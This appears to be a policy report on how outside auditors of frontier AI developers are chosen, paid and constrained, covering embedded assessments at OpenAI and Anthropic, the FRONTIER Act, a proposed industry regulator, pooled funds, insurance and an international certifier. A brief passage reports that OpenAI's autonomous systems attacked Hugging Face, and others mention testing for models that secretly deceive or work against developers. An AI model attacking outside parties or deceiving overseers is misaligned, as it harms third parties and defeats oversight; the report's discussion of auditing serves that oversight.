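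Redactions also make a tester's mistakes harder to find. Readers who cannot see METR's main evidence have to rely on its judgement and reputation. A less scrupulous evaluator under the same terms could judge a developer leniently with little risk of being caught, even if it received no fee.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem. It wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development.

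OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms on which an outside tester works. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refuses.

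The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because a tester could discover a danger and be unable to tell the public. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a model's release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not an outside regulator.

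Apollo agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI pays for their time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, under which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

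| Tester and developer | Payment and support | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No payment; equipment and workspace | Confidential information, but not the whole report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | More than it can with METR; detailed terms unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; computing, devices and workspace | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
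| Apollo at OpenAI | Payment unclear; computing and staff support | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| METR at OpenAI | No payment, under METR's general policy | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Payment unclear | Confidential information |

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least like an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of such an offer could influence an evaluator far more than a fee could.

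Several researchers complained that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

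By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had accepted the pilot even though it considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, which suggests that testers have little bargaining power. A tester that insists on better terms may get no access, and the developer can invite another. Still, OpenAI admitted these groups voluntarily, and Apollo is free to describe the limits, so the public can discount its findings accordingly.

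### What a full audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for stronger testing. It calls for auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry. An audit would cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses internally. Auditors would need to interview staff and see training processes, records of computing use and minutes of decisions.

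Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches best practice at the start of 2026, in which auditors still rely heavily on what a company tells them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and a broader look at the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible; at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Apollo's pilot may go deeper than earlier tests of finished models, but by Meinke's account it is much too narrow to meet the second level, which requires a view of the whole company.

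To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before taking jobs with companies they had audited. Company staff would also have to wait before joining their auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and several American bills would have governments license them. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

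Some of the people who made these proposals work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits. But unlike the autumn agreements, the proposals would also subject those organisations to supervision and possible loss of accreditation.

Standard contracts could help today's unpaid testers more than new funding would. METR and Transluce already refuse fees, but each developer still negotiates its own terms for what the testers can see and publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public version of an audit may need redactions, but they would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion, and whether the developer had removed trade secrets or merely embarrassing facts.

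## Which plans would have AI developers pay for their own oversight?

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company can choose its auditor and negotiate the price. More developed plans would also have developers pay for oversight. Under a bill in Congress, government-licensed private verifiers would compete for developers' business. Alternatively, the industry could fund a single regulator or a common pool that hires assessors, or the law could require developers to buy insurance. The bill would let developers choose their examiners, the same arrangement that did so much harm in bond ratings, but Congress could remove that choice and keep the rest of the plan.

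### A promise to hire an auditor

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies made voluntary commitments to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

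The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. The auditors, who have no deadline for finishing, could therefore start before the developers have written the standards to be checked.

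Avani Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic's management system. She complained in November that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the major risks.

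Schellman sells accredited assessments, so it would gain if the companies had to use accredited assessors, but the criticism is still right. Desai's proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of quality, would still let a developer hire and pay its own auditor. Rating agencies had plenty of qualified staff in 2006, and that did not prevent their conflicts of interest.

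### Verifiers that compete for customers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to audit AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea behind IVOs, which she calls "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety it wants, developers must buy oversight from a private regulator, and the government holds those regulators to account for the results. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Supporters think private verifiers would understand the technology better than an agency could, and that competition would keep their methods up to date.

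*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal think tank LawAI, traces how these ideas reached legislatures. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. It backed a failed California bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them will help a company defend itself in court but won't protect it completely.

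An AI developer has reason to buy a certificate that helps it in court, even if the certificate is no evidence of safety. Similarly, bond issuers needed a recognised rating whether or not investors believed it.

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Probably no more than about half a dozen American companies meet both tests. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risks are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh them.

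The bill treats payment differently in two kinds of audit. Companies that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, including the very large developers, need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, and it sets no price, minimum term of appointment or limit on switching between IVOs.

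Some of these gaps may close later, because the bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding sources. An applicant for a licence would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. That would be hard for an IVO that gets most of its income from two AI companies, unless independence only means not owning shares in them.

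If six developers divide their business equally among three IVOs, each IVO has two customers. By the arithmetic of the boiler example, leniency toward one of them is then profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. An IVO with only one customer would have almost nothing left to protect if it lost that customer. Work for smaller developers would help, but probably not much, because the biggest companies will need the most expensive assessments.

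The FRONTIER Act would raise the chance of exposure in three ways. An IVO would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it from the government. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check an earlier finding. Congress's audit office would also report every year on how independent the IVOs were, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

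The penalties are less convincing. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The rule is demanding, but the UN carbon board found it difficult to suspend validators when it had few to spare, and the same problem would arise in a market with three IVOs. Lawsuits would add little deterrence. Victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model could sue the IVO that had assessed it only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Spain lost its case over the Prestige oil spill because it could not prove recklessness, which is easier to establish than wilful misconduct.

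LawAI identifies the developer's power to select and pay its verifier as the key flaw in this model. Competition between verifiers does not fix this flaw and may make it worse, since American car-testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. But a licensing system does not require letting developers choose their verifiers. The bill would already have the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to fund a public register. Congress could extend that fee to cover the assessments and have the Under Secretary assign the IVOs, which would still compete for licences.

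### A brokers' regulator for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. As a self-regulatory organization (SRO), it works under a government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join, so they can't escape its fees by finding a more lenient inspector. FINRA charges firms according to their income, number of registered staff and trading, with separate charges for registration and examinations. With some 3,000 members, it can risk angering one of them. Twelve of its board members represent the public and ten represent the industry.

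Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a similar body for AI, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Hassabis wanted it to open before the end of the year, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who had suggested the FINRA model in April, thought these proposals left out most of the details that would determine whether such a body worked.

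In Thomas's design, every American company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the SRO. The SRO's own staff would examine the companies and test their models, including those used only internally, and a company could not deploy a model until it passed. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court. The supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget. If the SRO failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own.

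A charge on computing providers would fund the SRO, and the providers would pass the cost on to all their customers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If the SRO employed 200 of them and providers sold $400 billion of computing a year, a 0.05% charge would cover the engineers' salaries. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate to keep the industry from underfunding the SRO or letting it grow unchecked.

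This would only partly reduce the power of a developer that threatened to stop paying, because some of the companies collecting the charge would also be under examination. Google and Microsoft sell computing on a vast scale and also develop AI models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Still, a legal duty to pay at a fixed rate would give these companies far less leverage than a contract they could cancel.

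The danger is that the leading companies could write rules to suit themselves, such as weak standards or costly ones that a smaller rival could not meet. Thomas's main protection is a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. The supervisor, not the SRO, would decide which companies had to join. Thomas also argues that members would want strict enforcement against their competitors.

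That last argument works better for enforcement than for writing rules, because every member can gain from a weak rule that applies to all of them. When the ship-inspection society ABS proposed tighter surveys of old tankers, the other leading societies weakened or postponed some of its proposals. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent member would also need the support of a majority of the board's industry members, so the industry could keep out anyone it expected to be too strict. Thomas wants this rule so that the companies will respect the independent members. It would be safer to let the industry comment on candidates without giving it a veto.

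Independence is also why Thomas prefers a private board to a government agency. American presidents can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, but they could not dismiss the SRO's board. Its members would serve staggered terms longer than a president's four-year term.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would be described as self-regulatory, like FINRA, but would not have FINRA's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within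 the administration. They had not announced the body's launch by early December.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, 李 (2026) writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the draft order. The White House then told the other three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Five days after the report appeared, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord.

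The planned Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided who could join or whether it should test models itself, and its enforcement powers are unclear. 李's account of its planned structure does not mention funding. If the founders pay for it, they will be funding a body that is both scheme owner and accreditor.

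An auditor could then have a conflict of interest even without taking a fee from the company it examines. An auditor that issued a damaging report on OpenAI would later have to renew its accreditation with a body that OpenAI had helped create and perhaps still funded. The companies could reduce this risk by giving accreditation decisions to people they cannot remove. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's AI testing centre, although the companies had not approached everyone on their list. Such advisers would bring credibility, but they could not make up for a board that the founders control.

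Some people in the industry also worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, may have little part in writing its standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could still have to meet the standards later if their models became capable enough. In Thomas's plan, a government supervisor would decide whether they had to.

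### A common fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a pooled fund that would hire assessors for all developers. Because the assessors would work for the fund, a developer could not replace one whose findings it disliked. The fund could also set a fee high enough for thorough work, which would stop developers from haggling it down.

If six developers each paid $30 million a year into such a fund, it would have $180 million to spend. An assessor that criticised one company's model would keep its contract. If that company stopped paying in protest, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, while an IVO with two customers paying equal fees would lose half if one left.

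The fund is much weaker if contributions are voluntary. A company could threaten to leave whenever it expected a bad report, and if it left, the others might wonder why they should keep paying for scrutiny a competitor had escaped. People have suspected the World Health Organization of going easy on its donors, and such suspicion would be even harder to dispel for an AI fund with six donors.

Companies could make withdrawal less of a threat by paying several years' contributions in advance. A law that made payment compulsory would be better. The Gujarat trial of pooled payment is much stronger evidence for a compulsory fund than for a voluntary one, because the factories could not refuse the audit or the auditor.

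Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly, so at least one developer might join a pooled fund voluntarily. But pooled funding would not determine what assessors can see or publish. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report even though METR takes no payment from Anthropic. The fund would need to negotiate standard terms for access and publication with all its members. It could negotiate from a stronger position than any single assessor if its members did not control it.

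The fund would also need managers. If developers chose them, the managers could learn to hire undemanding assessors, and the conflict of interest would return at the level of the fund's management.

### Putting the insurer's money at risk

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a model's safety. An insurer must pay whenever the developer is liable for a harm that the policy covers, even if the insurer made an honest mistake, whereas a certifier loses money only if somebody shows that it did its job badly.

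Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover for $8 million a year. The insurer thinks the yearly chance of a full claim is one in 200, so it expects to pay out an average of $5 million a year and keep $3 million. If the true chance is one in 50, it will pay out an average of $20 million a year and lose $12 million. It therefore has good reason to estimate the risk accurately before it sells the policy. The developer can look for a cheaper insurer, but an insurer that ignores the danger risks its own money.

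An insurer would need technical experts and could hire the organisations that test models now. Those organisations would then work for a customer that wants accurate results. Ship inspection began in much the same way, with inspectors who worked for insurers.

An AI disaster could cost far more than any insurance policy would pay. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the developer has $1 billion of cover, a safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million a year to society but only $1 million to the insurer. The insurer would sensibly ignore the safeguard if demanding and checking it cost more than $1 million a year. No payment would be adequate for a disaster that killed millions of people, and the insurer might be bankrupt anyway.

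American nuclear insurance is a partial model for such a plan. The law requires the owner of a large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Six AI developers would each have to promise about $2.7 billion to provide the same amount. The largest could afford that, and every developer would have a strong reason to care whether its rivals were careful.

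Even $16 billion would cover only a fraction of the damage in the worst cases. Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, much as rating agencies had to guess how many mortgages would default together. Insurers lose money when they guess wrong, so they have a reason to be careful, but they would still lack the data. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more useful for harms such as costly cyberattacks than for the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most. It also works only if courts hold developers liable. Laws like SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, would reduce insurers' potential losses and so weaken their reason to be careful.

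### Who could refuse a model?

A developer has more reason to seek a lenient examiner if the examiner can keep the developer's model off the market. The plans differ widely in who would have that power.

| Plan | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the fee | Who can refuse a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer and the auditor | Only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer and the IVO | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
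| Thomas's SRO | The SRO, which uses its own staff | The SRO, within legal limits and with its supervisor's approval | The SRO, subject to appeal |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided, but the Authority would accredit auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pooled fund | The fund | The fund | Nobody, unless a law adds the power |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The insurer, in competition with others | An insurer, by refusing cover, if the law bans uninsured models |

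Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model even if an IVO found its safeguards inadequate. The company would have to describe its response within 14 days, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was enough. The fines in that section, up to $1 million a day, are for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports, not for leaving a weakness unrepaired. Without such a penalty, an honest verdict would do less harm to the developer, so the developer may put less pressure on the IVO, but the verdict would also be less useful.

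If an IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to a hearing and an appeal to the courts. The Secretary does not depend on developers' fees but answers to the president. Thomas recounts that in 2026 the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. The bill would clearly improve on that by requiring written reasons and court review.

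Thomas's SRO would also have a government supervisor, built around the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. If the centre became the supervisor, the White House could put pressure on the SRO through the centre's powers over rules and budgets. Thomas would limit those powers by requiring the supervisor to give reasons for its rulemaking and allowing the SRO to challenge it in court. The legal limits on the computing charge would also give the SRO some protection, because the supervisor could not punish it by cutting its income below the minimum.

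## Could an international certifier of frontier AI live on developers' fees?

Developers could easily afford the fees. Testing the world's leading models would cost very roughly $100 million to $750 million a year. If six developers split the higher figure equally, each would pay $125 million, or about 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion. Making them pay would be harder, because an international body has no power to tax companies. Governments would have to make its certificate a condition of doing business. The body would also have very few payers, most of them probably in one country.

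### Updating Curl's estimate

In 2024 Curl estimated that audit fees could bring an international AI organisation about $10 million a year. Some 45 companies could afford to build their own large general-purpose models, and each would pay around $200,000, for a total of $9 million before rounding. Curl thought they could afford the fee because listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with one financial reporting law. The fees were only meant to supplement other income. Curl put the cost of an international body that enforces AI standards at $50 million to $500 million a year, so $9 million would cover at most 18% of that.

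The price now looks too low and the number of payers too high. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, $200,000 buys about ten weeks of one person's time. Few of the 45 companies train frontier models.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) provide a better basis for the price in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They asked 11 specialists at AI developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people a full audit of one model would require within the next few years. Four kinds of test make up most of the work: attacks by outside experts, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Each could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Governance, data and security checks need far fewer. The low estimates add up to about 4.5 person-years per model, and the high ones to about 38.

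The certifier's yearly budget is then

B = m × (s × w + c) + k

where m is the number of models it tests, s is the person-years each one needs, w is the cost of a person-year, c is the computing for each model and k is the fixed cost of management, security and writing standards. Suppose six developers each produce two major models a year. The figures for computing and fixed costs below are guesses.

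| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 12 | 12 |
| Staff cost per model | $4.5 million | $38 million |
| Computing per model | $2 million | $20 million |
| Fixed costs | $20 million | $50 million |
| Total | $98 million | $746 million |
| Fee for each of six developers | $16.3 million | $124.3 million |
| Share of a $40 billion revenue | 0.04% | 0.31% |

The true cost probably lies well inside this range, because the tests are unlikely to all need the fewest people or all need the most. The specialists gave their answers in early 2024, and AI tools may since have reduced the staff needed and increased the computing needed.

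Anthropic already plans to spend about $200 million a year on paid evaluation, more than its share of even the high budget. An equal fee would be much harder on a small developer. One with $2 billion in revenue would pay 0.8% of it under the low budget and 6.2% under the high one. The certifier could instead charge in proportion to revenue, but it would then depend more on its largest payers.

### If the largest payer left

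A certifier funded equally by six developers would lose 17% of its income if one left. The loss could be greater if fees were proportional to revenue. To measure how concentrated the AI market is, Stein and colleagues assumed that two firms had 25% of the market each and four had 12.5% each. With those shares, the certifier would lose a quarter of its income if one of the two largest firms left, and half if both did. By comparison, Huawei, the largest applicant, files about 2.4% of WIPO's international patent applications.

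If Curl's 45 companies had paid equally, each would have supplied about 2% of the budget, much like WIPO's applicants. But adding the smaller companies back would hardly reduce the frontier developers' shares. If 39 smaller companies paid $200,000 each towards the low budget, they would contribute $7.8 million, and each of the six frontier developers would still supply 15%. To share the funding much more evenly, the certifier would have to charge small companies far more than it spends on testing them.

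If a developer left, the certifier would lose less than that developer's fees, because it would also have less work. Under the low budget with equal fees, it would lose $16.3 million in income but no longer spend $13 million testing the developer's two models, leaving a lasting gap of $3.3 million. If the developer had been paying a quarter of the budget, the gap would be $11.5 million. The certifier could survive either gap, but it would no longer be inspecting a leading AI company, which matters more than the lost money.

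A government could do more harm than a single company by ordering all the developers in its country not to pay. If the six developers paid equal fees and four of them were American, the US government could remove two-thirds of the certifier's income this way. By comparison, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget. Fees would therefore protect the certifier from most governments but could leave it more dependent on the United States than the UN is.

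A reserve would give the certifier time to adjust if it lost payers. A reserve of one year's spending, $98 million under the low budget, would last four years without any spending cuts if the certifier lost a payer that provided 25% of its income. It would last a year and a half if four of six equal payers boycotted the certifier. Building that reserve from a 10% surcharge would take ten years, so founding governments or developers would have to pay most of it at the start. The reserve should have a ceiling, to avoid the waste that followed the UN carbon-credit board's large surplus.

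### Charging by the release or by the year

Under the low budget, the certifier could charge each of the six developers $16.3 million a year or charge $8.2 million per model. The two fees raise the same amount only if the developers release a total of 12 models a year.

| Models released | Certifier's costs | Income from a fee per release | Income from an annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $74 million | $0 | $98 million |
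| 12 | $98 million | $98 million | $98 million |
| 24 | $176 million | $196 million | $98 million |

If the certifier charges a fee per release, each extra model brings in $8.2 million and costs $6.5 million to test, so the certifier earns more when developers release models more often. During a pause it would have no income but would still have to pay its engineers and fixed costs. A one-year reserve would last about 16 months. If a government asked the certifier's managers whether a pause was wise, they would know that a pause would hurt the certifier's finances.

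Developers could also avoid a fee charged for each release by calling a new model an update, or by using it only inside the company. The certifier would then earn nothing for testing that model.

An annual fee removes these problems, but if the number of models doubled, the certifier would have to test them all with the same money. Its staff might then rush, as American patent examiners do when they have too little time. The certifier could reduce this risk by charging for computing at cost and recalculating the annual fee each year from the previous year's workload. It would still be short of staff in the first busy year, when it could also draw on the reserve.

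The annual fee should be due in January, before the certifier has seen any of that year's models, and it should cover repeat tests. If a developer had to pay $8.2 million again after each failure, the certifier would profit whenever it failed a model. Excessive strictness is a less familiar danger than leniency, but a developer whose model had just failed would readily suspect it.

### Who sets the price, and who votes?

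A price written into a treaty would be hard for either the certifier or the companies to manipulate, but it would soon be out of date. In 2024 Stein and colleagues used salary websites that put a deep-learning engineer's pay at $150,000 to $182,000. Two years later Thomas assumed a full cost of $1 million for a particularly good engineer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but if a treaty set fees based on the first, the certifier couldn't hire the people it needed. WIPO's patent fees are easier to change than a treaty, yet they still date from 2008.

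If the certifier set its own price, it could overcharge companies that had no alternative. As a reasonable compromise, the treaty could fix the fee formula, and member governments could approve the figures each year from audited accounts. If they failed to agree, the previous year's fee would continue, adjusted for changes in engineers' pay. A single government could then block a change to the formula but could not cut off the certifier's income.

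Developers will want votes in return for their money. Curl suggests separating votes from contributions among member states, as the physics laboratory CERN does by giving each member one vote regardless of how much it contributes. The same principle could apply to companies, which would pay fees but have no vote. They should be able to comment on draft standards and challenge a bill, but a developer with a vote on the budget could punish the certifier for an unfavorable verdict by voting to cut its funding, even while paying its own fees.

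Some proposals would give industry more power than this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund as effective partnerships with companies on their governing bodies. Neither certifies those companies, so they are a poor guide here. The paper also treats the Forest Stewardship Council's three equal chambers as a model for limiting industry capture, but the economic chamber's record of blocking motions makes the council a less encouraging example.

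### Public inspectors or private firms?

The testers in this budget could be the certifier's own staff or private firms that it appoints. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. The systems covered aircraft, medical devices, company accounts, securities ratings, radio equipment, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

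Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. They also did more in concentrated markets, which have fewer firms to inspect. For example, American aviation officials examine aircraft makers directly, while private laboratories test most radio devices. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 US officials who work on auditing aviation and 1,200 on medical devices, but about 30 on securities ratings.

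Frontier AI looks more like aviation than radio equipment on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to run the tests that require access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Private firms could check governance, ordinary security and performance on standard tests, under public supervision. A public body could appoint them from a pool, so they would not depend on developers for repeat work.

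Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the nine cases show how governments divide the work, not which arrangement catches the most faults. They also rank the industries by rough proxies, such as using the number of news results to measure public concern. The argument for public testing of dangerous abilities rests more on common sense about secrets and incentives than on the comparison.

Their staffing estimate is useful, but it rests on the weak assumption that the need for auditors grows with revenue. They took the number of officials per billion dollars of industry revenue and multiplied it by their estimate of generative AI revenue in the United States in 2024, $25 billion. At aviation's ratio, American AI would need 600 to 900 auditors, and at the ratio for medical devices, 100 to 200. The low budget above would pay for only 54 engineers and the high one for 456. But the amount of testing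 needed depends on how many models there are and how dangerous they might be, and revenue can grow tenfold without either changing.

Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public funds and industry fees, which fits their division of labour. Developers could pay a common charge for the routine checks by appointed firms, while governments paid for the sensitive tests, where independence matters most. Using the routine fees to subsidise the sensitive tests would be unwise, because a developer that disliked the sensitive tests could then put pressure on both kinds of test.

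### What would make a developer submit?

Curl's estimate holds only if member states pass laws that require leading AI companies to undergo the organisation's audits. Without such laws, certification would be voluntary, and developers would have little reason to pay for it because most customers already buy AI without it.

Requiring a certificate for market access is the most promising way to get developers to seek certification. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a fifth of it in countries that require the certificate. By refusing, it would risk losing $8 billion a year to avoid a fee of $16 million to $124 million. The fee would hardly affect its decision, and it would care much more about delays, leaked secrets and the chance of failing.

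The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, checks whether countries supervise their airlines properly but cannot ground a plane, so governments enforce its standards. The United States can ban airlines from a country whose regulator falls short of those standards, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet them. Trager and colleagues want similar rules for AI, under which participating countries would refuse AI products from places without certification and might also refuse to sell those places advanced chips. The researchers think trade law would permit these restrictions as long as they served safety and did not discriminate arbitrarily.

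Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Trager and colleagues accept that import rules would have to develop further before they worked well for AI. Governments could enforce a ban against a company that sells subscriptions and has local offices, but a model that anyone can download has no seller to block and might bring in no income to pay a fee.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Proper testing can reveal how a developer trains its models, and Trager and colleagues expect that secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced firms directly. They describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency protects intelligence from governments by letting only a few staff see it, having them sign non-disclosure agreements, and punishing leaks. A certifier could copy these measures, but Trager and colleagues doubt that this would fully solve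 the problem. A developer that thinks a training method is worth billions won't reveal it for a discount on the fee, and its government may forbid disclosure.

### Rival certifiers

The United States and China might each prefer a certifier run by its friends. Curl asks why a country worried about the strategic importance of AI would defer to an international agency when it could set standards and export controls with a few allies. Trager and colleagues see some advantages in such clubs, which could start sooner and whose members would trust each other with more information. Outsiders, though, would have less reason to respect a club's standards. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, describes another alternative, in which a jurisdiction with a large market regulates on its own and relies on its rules having effects abroad. This is often called the "Brussels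 effect", after the EU.

Two certifiers would cost more than one. If four developers used one certifier and two used the other, and each certifier had the $20 million in fixed costs from the low budget, each developer's fee would rise from $16.3 million to $18 million at the larger certifier and $23 million at the smaller. The smaller certifier would lose half its income if either customer left.

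Whether the two certifiers competed for customers would depend on which certificates other countries accepted. Suppose Brazil requires a certificate for frontier models. If it accepts either one, each developer can apply to the more lenient certifier, which gives both certifiers a reason to relax their standards. If it requires both, developers cannot choose the more lenient certifier, but they pay two fees and wait for two sets of tests. If it accepts only one, it takes a side in a dispute between its largest trading partners.

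The electrical industry has found a partial answer. Under the rules of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which Trager and colleagues describe, certification bodies review each other's work and countries may not repeat tests that another country has done. Mutual recognition of this kind for AI would require each country to let other countries' inspectors examine its methods closely. American and Chinese officials might allow that for simple tests, such as whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack, but they are unlikely to allow it for tests that depend on knowing how a model works inside.

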